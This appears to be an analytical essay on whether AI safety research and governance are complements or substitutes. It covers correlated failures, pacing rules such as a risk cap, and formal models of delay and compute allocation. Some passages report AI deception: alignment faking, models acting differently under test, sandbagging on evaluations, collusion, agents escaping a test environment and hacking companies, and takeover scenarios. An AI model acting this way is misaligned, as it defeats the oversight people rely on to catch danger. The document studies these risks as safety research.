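Suppose there are only two layers, research fails 30 per cent of the time, and governance fails in 30 per cent of those cases. The risk of catastrophe is then 9 per cent, and halving the failure rate of research lowers it by 4.5 percentage points. If the failure rate of governance has already been halved, the risk starts at 4.5 per cent, and the same research lowers it by only 2.25 points. A funder who counts expected deaths will therefore see the two layers as substitutes, because better governance halves the value of the research. A funder who measures the proportional reduction in risk will see no interaction, because the research halves the risk in both cases.

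Even so, it can be right to fund both. Suppose each layer starts with a failure rate of 80 per cent, so the risk is 64 per cent. The first three halvings cost $10 million, $20 million and $40 million for research, and $15 million, $30 million and $60 million for governance. A funder with $75 million can halve each rate twice, which lowers the risk to 4 per cent. Funding research alone would lower it to 8 per cent, and funding governance alone would lower it to 16 per cent. But if every halving of research cost only $10 million, the best plan would be to buy seven of them and no governance, for a risk of 0.5 per cent. The case for funding both layers therefore depends on each halving costing more than the last. This lends some support to Dafoe's advice to work on all the promising strands, even if the strands are substitutes.

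The halving rule also helps assess the argument that politics is hopeless. If governance fails 95 per cent of the time, a campaign that lowers this to 90 per cent cuts the risk by about a twentieth. Technical researchers could achieve the same reduction by lowering their failure rate from 30 per cent to 28.4, so the campaign is competitive only if it costs no more than that small technical improvement.

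It is easier to see how governance could prevent a catastrophe alone than how research could. In Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), a developer stays safe by keeping its most powerful system within the range of capabilities it can handle. Safety progress widens that range, and restraint limits how capable the system becomes. Carlsmith notes that enough restraint would avoid the problem, because nobody would build superintelligent agents at all. Research can prevent a catastrophe only if companies use the results, though they may do so voluntarily if a technique is cheap or improves the product.

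### Techniques with the same weaknesses

If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is still 10 per cent and nine of the ten add no protection. Dung and Mai (2025) use this contrast in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to argue that researchers should find out which safety techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

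The comparison covered seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback from, respectively, human raters, another AI system and a supervisor weaker than the model. In a fourth, AI systems debate each other before a human judge. A fifth alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. A sixth builds a capable system gradually from tasks that a person has broken into easier parts. The last is a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

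Four of the seven failure modes are developers' unwillingness to pay for safety, very fast or sudden growth in capabilities, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and collusion between AI systems. The fifth is emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other areas. The last two are tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it, and safety training that generalizes to new situations in dangerous ways.

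Dung and Mai asked whether each technique would plausibly fail under each condition, and which of these conditions several techniques shared. They relied on theoretical arguments and earlier studies, ran no experiments of their own, and described the analysis as highly exploratory. The three cheap feedback techniques shared almost all their failure modes. All three fit the usual way of training AI models and rely on checking work being easier than doing it. The Scientist AI and the gradual method had the fewest failure modes, but they are so costly that private companies probably won't adopt them. Debate and altered representations covered most of each other's weaknesses, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. Dangerous generalisation from training threatened every technique except one.

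They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. This seems right, but a list of shared conditions doesn't show how often techniques fail together. Some conditions may be far more likely than others, and two techniques at risk in the same condition won't necessarily both fail.

Software engineers have measured how often redundant systems fail together. They sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote of the outputs, which works very well if the errors are independent. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, described in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), separately written programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. AI-written programs seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*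 (2026) cites a repetition of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which also found substantial common failure. It also cites a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have allowed. A gain of that size can still make redundant safeguards worth having.

### Two layers that each fail 30 per cent of the time

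Suppose again that research and governance each fail 30 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 9 per cent of cases, but if governance fails whenever research does, both fail in 30 per cent.

A shared cause can put the risk between these figures. Suppose 20 per cent of possible futures are hard, perhaps because companies are racing, and each layer fails 90 per cent of the time in them. In the other 80 per cent, each layer fails 15 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails 30 per cent of the time overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3). But if the failures are independent within each kind of future, the chance that both layers fail is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.15², or 18 per cent. That is twice the figure for fully independent layers, and nine-tenths of it comes from the hard futures.

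| Change | Research fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 18% |
| Research fails half as often in easy futures | 24% | 17.1% |
| Research fails a third less often in hard futures | 24% | 12.6% |
| Half as many hard futures | 22.5% | 10.1% |

The research programmes in the second and third rows improve the overall success rate equally, yet one lowers the risk six times as much as the other. Researchers who want to back up governance should therefore work on the cases where governance is likely to fail. The halving rule is still correct, but it applies to the failure rate of research in those cases.

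When failures coincide as much as possible, the stronger layer fails only if the weaker one does too, so the risk equals the stronger layer's failure rate, which is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule. If both layers fail 30 per cent of the time, lowering one rate to 20 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and lowering the other to 20 per cent as well doesn't lower it further. If the layers fail independently, the same two improvements lower the risk from 9 per cent to 6 per cent and then to 4 per cent. Coinciding failures therefore raise the risk and make the layers closer substitutes, so a funder has less reason to pay for both.

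### Whether research and governance fail for the same reasons

A fast race to develop AI could defeat both safety research and governance. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work. In a race, a cautious company may also have little time to slow down before its rivals catch up, and competition between countries complicates the case for domestic rules.

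Governance might make such futures rarer. Dung and Mai think political action is central to making developers willing and able to pay for safety, and that it could be enormously valuable in shaping how AI develops. Governance of this kind makes techniques less likely to fail, rather than providing a second chance after they fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat bad global governance as a risk factor that weakens people's defences against many threats. They mean something broader than rules about AI, but the same arithmetic applies. If better international cooperation lowered c, g and e by 20 per cent each, p would fall by 49 per cent.

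Undetected deception is another possible shared cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model that behaves well only during tests could mislead the company's researchers and, if the regulator relies on similar tests, the regulator too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence of safeguards, from evaluating a system and limiting its access to authorising, monitoring and intervening, and warns that the same institutions may support several of them. If one agency does the evaluating, authorising and monitoring, a single mistake could weaken all three.

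Other causes affect only one layer. Alignment may be too hard to solve even with plenty of time, and this wouldn't prevent a treaty. Lobbyists can defeat a bill without making any training method less reliable. Success in one layer can even cause failure in the other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They think advocates should be ready to use an accident to argue for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. On balance, haste probably makes the failures of research and governance positively correlated, though it's hard to say how strongly.

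A law that only requires companies to use a particular technique isn't a separate layer, because it gives no protection if the technique fails. The both-needed formula applies, so the law and the research are complements. A rule is a separate layer if it would still give protection when the techniques that companies rely on had failed without anyone noticing. A cap on the size of training runs would still limit how powerful AI systems could be, and a ban on connecting them to weapons would still limit what they could do. A duty to pass a safety test would give no protection if the test was the technique that had failed.

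## Rules that cannot work until research supplies the measurements

Many proposals for slowing AI development, such as compulsory safety tests, depend on methods that don't exist yet. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build both kinds of tool. They did not yet ask any company to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

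The blogger thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the statement with comments from signatories. One of them, a Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes, explained that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) uses "technical AI governance" to mean analysis and tools that can help people govern AI by showing where to intervene, whether a measure is likely to work and how to enforce it. Some of this work, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, is ordinary safety research, while some, such as checking what the chips in a data centre are doing, is closer to computer security. Both kinds can be called measurement research.

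### Four ways to slow AI development

About a week after the statement came out, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, suggested four rules that the US government could impose on American companies in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group spent less than a week on the paper and calls its proposals tentative. It would start with the simplest rule and move towards the more demanding ones, using only one of the two middle rules.

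| Rule | What companies must do | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their most capable models | Whether any such training is going on |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Who uses the computing power, and whether the research comes out |
| Nine-month lag | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | When each model finished training, and which of its tasks count as AI research |
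| Risk cap | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a limit, such as 1% a month | How likely a catastrophe is |

A pause needs the least measurement. The government could tell companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, and auditors would only have to look for exceptions. The AI Futures Project admits that companies could still stockpile training data for later and find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

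Checking the minimum shares requires more detailed accounts but no scientific advance. Auditors have to confirm that the customers are outsiders and that the company isn't using them to produce training data. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, although it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

Telling safety research apart from research that makes models more capable would be much harder, and regulators probably couldn't do it, because most projects do some of both. The AI Futures Project instead proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

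Its drawback is that companies may keep their best systems out of experiments that would reveal how those systems work. The group would therefore begin with a share of about 5 per cent and raise it only if the published work improved safety without speeding up AI too much. But judging this requires measuring capabilities after all. Indexes that combine the results of many tests already exist, though a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating.

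To enforce the nine-month lag, auditors would have to check a date and decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research. A date is easier to check than a level of capability, which the AI Futures Project considered using as the limit instead. The group thinks auditors could learn to classify the tasks with some practice. Legislators wouldn't need to know in advance how much AI will speed up AI research, because working with older models would slow companies down only a little if the effect is small and a lot if it is large.

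Under the risk cap, outside assessors with access like an employee's would estimate how much risk each company is about to create, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company could stay under the limit by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. The cap could also slow development most when the systems are most dangerous, whereas a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time while they are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the cap the best of the four if regulators can carry it out well. But assessors still lack a method for estimating the risk. A report on the risks at leading companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains no numerical estimates.

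### A limit of one per cent a month

To illustrate the cap, the AI Futures Project imagined a takeoff. This is the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the imagined takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With the cap, the chance falls to around 40 per cent while the US stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, each can create an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month.

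Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. The chance of getting through all of them safely is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 per cent, so the chance of a takeover is 42 per cent. On the hazard scale, H falls from 1.39 to 0.54. However, 18 months is the length of the takeoff at full speed, and the cap is meant to lengthen it. If it lasts a year longer at 1 per cent a month, the chance of a takeover rises to 60 per cent. To keep that chance at 40 per cent, the cap would have to be about 0.57 per cent a month.

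The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the 40 per cent are judgments. The AI Futures Project gave them as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Formal models of pacing have since used figures from the proposal, but that doesn't make the figures more certain.

Even if everyone accepted the limit, assessors would have trouble telling whether a company had met it. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. The limit of one per cent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse outcome. The AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high, yet thinks companies may find it extremely difficult to meet. Aviation regulators can compare their estimates with accident records, but nobody can do that for an AI takeover, which would probably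 happen only once.

Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent. With equal weights, the average is 2.55 per cent and the company fails. If the first assessor has nine-tenths of the weight, the average is 0.59 per cent and the company passes. Past experience would not show which weights were right. The assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. An early sign of a takeover, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, is somewhat vague, while a late one, such as a billion deaths, is clear but may come long after governments have lost the power to intervene.

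### Research as an ingredient of governance

In the production function with inputs R and G, research and governance interact only through their effect on risk. With the risk cap, the amount of governance itself also depends on research. If W is the political will to adopt and enforce a rule, and M is the quality of the measurements the rule needs, then G is a function of both and the output is Y(R, G(W, M)). This adds a second kind of complementarity, because political will and measurement research can be complements even when alignment research and governance are substitutes.

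Suppose that success in either alignment research or governance is enough to avoid a catastrophe, and that alignment research has a 60 per cent chance of success. Governance succeeds if the government adopts a risk cap (a 50 per cent chance) and the measurements work (a 40 per cent chance). If these three events are independent, governance has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 68 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points an improvement in each kind of research would add to that chance, both at this level of political will and at a higher one.

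| Improvement | Government adopts the cap 50% of the time | Government adopts the cap 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60% | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Measurements work 50% of the time instead of 40% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Better political prospects make alignment research less valuable and measurement research more valuable. So the argument that funders should pay for research because politics is hopeless supports alignment research, but not measurement research.

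Governments can partly choose how much their rules depend on measurement. Suppose that a pause would work as well as a risk cap and needs no new measurements, but stops so much useful work that the government would adopt it only 20 per cent of the time. Governance then succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the same as with the cap if its measurements have a 40 per cent chance of working. If they had only a 30 per cent chance, advocates would do better to ask for the pause, and raising the chance to 35 per cent would not help because the pause would still be the better choice. Above 40 per cent, they should ask for the cap, and each further improvement in measurement makes success more likely.

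A crude rule therefore needs less research but probably more political will, which is a good reason to start measurement research before anybody wants to use it. The AI Futures Project similarly says that preparation could make pacing more effective and less costly. The first improvements in measurement may not be enough to change which rule a government should choose, so a small grant may look worthless even when a larger programme would be worth funding.

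### Which measurements are missing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each step of risk management for the most capable AI systems, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types. Of the 39 problems, 8 reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, 19 a poor fit with established risk management, and 12 a failure to put into practice what experts already agree on.

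Five of the eight gaps in consensus concern risk analysis, the step where assessors estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. At least four of these would hinder a risk cap. Experts have not agreed on how to keep tests valid as AI systems improve, how to predict real-world effects from test results, how much access outsiders need, or how to model dangers that affect one another. The fifth gap, how to trace outputs back to the model that produced them, matters less for a cap.

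Companies mostly avoid these problems by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, because it doesn't directly express how likely or severe a harm is. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases become less useful when the dangers are numerous or hard to model, and there are no historical data on loss of control.

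The 12 failures of implementation call for a different response. In many audits described as external, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to block the publication of bad results. Public funding, or having a regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, could help without any scientific discovery. The 19 problems of fit are harder to classify, since adapting methods from aviation or nuclear power probably takes both research and negotiation. The counts are only a rough guide to where work is needed. Ziosi and colleagues meant their list to be illustrative, and they warn that an area may have few listed problems because people don't yet understand it well enough to describe them.

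Such gaps can undermine a whole regulatory plan. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in the US. It proposed that companies evaluate their models for severe risks and hire independent auditors every year. Once the government had enough expertise, companies would also have to submit their most capable models for government evaluation before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. She concluded that it is a sequence with "unstated prerequisites", although it looks like a list of obligations.

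Nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and there are hardly any qualified auditors. Leading companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord, but the auditors will still need methods. The blueprint leaves much of this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, which would develop the methods with the companies whose models it will evaluate.

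Timing also matters because the blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would be gone and the federal ones couldn't yet function, so the new law could reduce protection until the measurements existed. This is worse than in the both-needed formula, where governance without research merely achieves nothing. The blueprint also lets a company release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline, so evaluations would matter less when CAISI was overloaded.

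Khan thought some rules could proceed without waiting for research. Congress could base transparency rules on the safety reports that companies already publish, and whistleblower protections on existing laws in other fields. Because there are only about five leading developers, government staff could perhaps assess their models sooner than a new industry of certified auditors could. Some of what is missing is legal definitions, which research grants are unlikely to provide. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

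### Pausing first and measuring later

The AI Futures Project thinks that, at least within the US, the government could require companies to pace development today "with essentially no further preparation", so pacing doesn't have to wait for new tools. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, are warier of slowing AI down, but they agree that domestic enforcement may already be feasible, because the government can threaten legal action.

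One company has already paused training at short notice. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all the leading companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The letter also called for independent third-party verification, so even this request depends on some measurement.

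Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought "Pacing the Frontier" was too soft. He argued that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed about it as much as they disagree about AI. He also doubted that security measures and oversight could control machines that improve themselves. On this view, being unable to measure the risk is a reason to stop. Crude rules and better measurement are then substitutes, because the rules become less necessary as measurement improves.

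Soares's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks governments must wait until the science is ready, but it is weaker when several countries have to stop together. A company that pauses its own training doesn't have to prove anything to a rival, while the US and China would each want evidence that the other had stopped. Fist and colleagues think a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

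Better technology might make less drastic agreements possible. For example, metering a data centre's power could help distinguish training from serving customers, because training is more likely to produce large, coordinated peaks. Nobody knows whether this would still work if the operator tried to disguise the training. Fist and colleagues say that, even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use their AI chips. They warn that without better methods, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it".

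Governments would also need measurements to decide when to begin and end a pause. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good by the time AI fully automates coding. But it warns that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that coding is fully automated. In August, its members' median dates for full automation of coding ranged from 2027 to 2030, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Khan expects the measurements and the auditing profession to take years to build.

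The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. It also estimates that China would catch up about a year after the US stopped. If the measurements for a risk cap took three years, the US would have to resume training under one of the cruder rules or let China catch up after the first year. An international agreement could provide more time, but unless the countries were willing to shut down most of their AI chips, they would probably need better ways to verify compliance first.

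## Delay that is worth only what research makes of it

Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time, and the value of that time depends on how much they learn in it. The economist Li Gan formally modeled this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* for the 18-month takeoff that the AI Futures Project imagined when it proposed a risk cap. In the model, the governance input is delay, and the research input is how fast safety researchers learn, which depends on their productivity and computing power.

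### Computing power, knowledge and two kinds of hazard

At full speed, a company in the model uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does.

Capability starts at 0, and the takeoff ends when it reaches 1. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. More capable models also help with the research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. If the company halves the share of compute for capability research, the takeoff ends only about four months later, because total compute keeps growing. At full speed, capability rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months, when three-quarters of the danger occurs.

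Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. With 5 per cent of compute, S grows by σ (sigma) each month. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that safety research receives. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

The state hazard h is the monthly danger of having a model of the present capability in use. The step hazard k is the danger of each unit of capability gained, which arises because nobody knows the properties of a stronger model before training it. Capability rises at speed v. If development takes twice as long, the company goes through the same steps, so the total step hazard stays the same before counting the effect of knowledge. But the company spends more months with each model, so the total state hazard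 rises. Knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. If it stayed at 1.2, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 70 per cent. The cumulative hazard H over the entire takeoff is 1.39, which corresponds to the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### The learning rate

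Nobody has measured σ. Gan inferred its value from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the risk cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. He treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with total compute held constant and safety research keeping its 5 per cent share.

A 40 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to H = 0.51. The pause itself adds only 0.02, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. The knowledge gained during the pause therefore has to reduce the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, about 36 per cent of its original value. This requires σ = 0.086 a month, since e^(−12 × 0.086) is 0.36. At this fitted rate, each month of research removes about 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

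### What a month of delay is worth

For a short pause, after which the company carries on exactly as it would have done, Gan derives the hazard saved per month:

value of a month = m × A − w

A one-month pause is worth mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained during the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start of the takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or 0.117. If the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and the month is worth 0.255. If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds the hazard w.

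A month of delay is worth less later in the takeoff because the model in use is more dangerous by then and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. At the usual learning rate, the value of a month's delay turns negative just before month 16.

Slower development can also raise the risk when safety research doesn't work. If the company cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its compute, the takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research yields nothing useful in that time, the longer takeoff raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model without being any better protected.

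The one exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the company later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. If hurried steps are more dangerous, the extra compute could make the pause increase the risk.

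Delay may not help even if researchers keep learning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a case where every model is equally dangerous per month, whatever its capability, and moving from one model to the next carries no danger. Researchers then learn at the same rate whether development is fast or slow, and slowing down only adds months of danger at the end. Delay helps only if it postpones something worse than the present models.

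### When faster learning makes delay less valuable

A simpler calculation, not in Gan's papers, shows how far delay and learning are complements. It leaves out the danger of waiting and assumes that a delay of D months at a learning rate of σ removes a share 1 − e^(−σD) of the later hazard. The table shows this share at the fitted rate, half that rate and twice that rate.

| Delay | σ = 0.043 | σ = 0.086 | σ = 0.172 |
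|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 12 months | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 24 months | 64% | 87% | 98% |

The benefit of delay depends only on σD, the learning rate multiplied by the length of the delay, so six months at twice the fitted rate do as much good as twelve months at the fitted rate. This is the multiplicative form with diminishing returns to the product.

The marginal value of delay is σe^(−σD). Differentiating again, this time with respect to σ, gives the cross-partial:

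e^(−σD) × (1 − σD)

Delay and learning are complements as long as σD, the learning rate times the length of the delay, is below 1. At the fitted rate, that means a delay of up to about 12 months, after which they are substitutes. For example, the first month of delay removes 8 per cent of the later hazard at the fitted rate and 16 per cent at twice that rate. The thirteenth month removes another 2.9 per cent of the original hazard at the fitted rate, but only 2.0 per cent at twice that rate, because faster learning has already removed most of the hazard.

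The turning point comes later when the outcome is measured as the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Delay and learning are then complements for about the first 17 months of delay if the chance of catastrophe without delay is 75 per cent, and for about the first 13 months if it is 25 per cent. Good safety research therefore strengthens the case for a six-month pause but weakens the case for extending a pause that has already lasted two years.

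### A risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may want to promise both that the hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development won't fall too far behind a rival's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can keep both promises. In its example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent a month each, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up.

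Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to learn enough to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety research, they learn 2.74 times as fast as usual and each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months (18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay), which seems to leave plenty of time.

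But this assumes the fitted learning rate. If research is half as productive and the models are just as dangerous, the same halvings take more than 34 months. The regulator can keep both promises only if productivity is at least 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value. That minimum falls to 0.41 if the limit on the delay is 24 months instead of 12, and rises to 0.72 if the limit is six months. Extra delay can make up for weak research, but no amount of delay is enough if research produces nothing.

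This minimum is also optimistic because it assumes the company spends all its compute on safety research for 30 months, which would leave none for developing the final model.

### Learning first and developing later

Gan proposes to keep both promises with a strategy called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't make its models more capable. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capability research can go at its original speed with 12.5 per cent of the compute instead of 50. The remaining 87.5 per cent goes to safety research until the takeoff ends in month 30.

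This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is exactly enough for the last step. (It is more than 5.8 halvings, because the last step has a step hazard as large as the state hazard, and cancelling this takes one more halving.)

The chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff is then 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit because the 75 per cent assumes the fitted research productivity. At half that productivity, with equally dangerous models, the risk at full speed would be about 94 per cent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a risk of 2 per cent.

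The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety, since a hazard of 0.049 every month for 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does much better because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time and reaches it only at the last step.

Most of the loss falls on customers. They receive nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have had. A company seems very unlikely to accept this. The plan also depends on compute continuing to double every six months, as Gan's model assumes, without revenue from customers to pay for it.

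Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services customers lose because of the promise. If the regulator could rule out any research productivity below the fitted value, the company could stop after 7.5 months of learning and keep 39 per cent of its compute for customers during the rest of the takeoff. Customers would then lose only 4.1 per cent of five-year services. The risk would be 8 per cent instead of 2, but the company would still stay within the ceiling. Measuring how well safety research works can therefore replace several months of delay, as well as make a risk cap enforceable.

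### More safety compute, slower development or both

A regulator can choose how much compute safety research receives, though not how productive that research is. Gan's model can therefore be used to compare the effects of more compute and a slowdown. The table shows the chance of catastrophe when safety research gets 5 or 25 per cent of compute, with and without the slowdown that stretches the takeoff to 30 months.

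| Share for safety research | Full speed | Slowed by a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 47% |
| 25% | 46% | 16% |

Gan reports three of these figures, and the 47 per cent follows from the same equations. More safety compute alone lowers the risk by 29 percentage points and the slowdown alone by 28, for a sum of 57. Together they lower it by 59, so they are very slightly complementary.

If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, with everything else in proportion, each measure alone lowers it by 13 points and both together lower it by 21. The inputs are then clearly substitutes, because their combined effect is less than the 26 points they would remove if their separate effects added up. As with the two halvings of H, whether the inputs are complements or substitutes depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

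This is consistent with the finding that delay is worthless without learning. Delay needs safety research to work, but not much more of it than companies already do. Researchers in the model already learn a good deal with 5 per cent of compute, and five times as much compute makes them learn only 1.6 times as fast. After a year at the fitted rate, σD is also close to 1, and the simpler calculation finds almost no interaction near that value.

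### Whose compute safety research should take

More compute for safety research has to come from either serving customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources by how much taking compute from each reduces the hazard per unit of services customers lose.

Moving compute from customers to safety research lets safety researchers learn faster without changing when each capability arrives. Taking the same compute from capability research speeds up their learning equally and also slows development. The slowdown gives knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability, though it also prolongs the exposure to each model.

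Gan lets a regulator take away 11.5 per cent of the services that customers would receive during the takeoff, equal to about two months of average service. If customers give up a constant share of compute throughout, safety research can have 14.8 per cent of total compute and customers keep 35.2 per cent. The table shows the effect of then giving safety research one more percentage point. Services are in the paper's own units, and the whole budget is 3.6.

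| | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in H | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| Services lost if customers can use all freed compute | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Services lost if they can use none of it | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The "freed compute" is the compute that capability research no longer needs once the takeoff is over. A point taken from capability research reduces H by 25 per cent more than a point taken from customers, and the difference is the net benefit of the slowdown. But taking the point from capability research also delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months. If customers could have used all the freed compute, they lose a lot by waiting, and it is better to take the compute from them instead. If they couldn't have used it, they only have to wait a little longer for better models, and it is better to take the compute from capability research.

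If customers can use more than 63.5 per cent of all compute after the takeoff, they should give up the extra compute for safety. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

At this budget, when safety research gets its compute matters more than where the compute comes from. If the shares of compute stay constant, taking compute from customers lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 58. If safety research instead starts with more than a third of all compute and gradually returns to 5 per cent by the middle of the capability range, the same loss of services lowers the risk to 51 per cent. The early start helps because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later hazard, and early services are worth less because compute is scarcer and the models are weaker. This plan causes no delay, and cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 percentage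 points.

The dividing line moves easily. Customers miss each further unit of compute more as they lose more of it, so with a service budget above about 30 per cent, compute should come from capability research even if customers could use everything it frees. The same is true at the smaller budget if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute. According to Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan cites, at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that served free users, so research's share could be below 64 per cent, but on those figures the extra compute should probably come from capability research.

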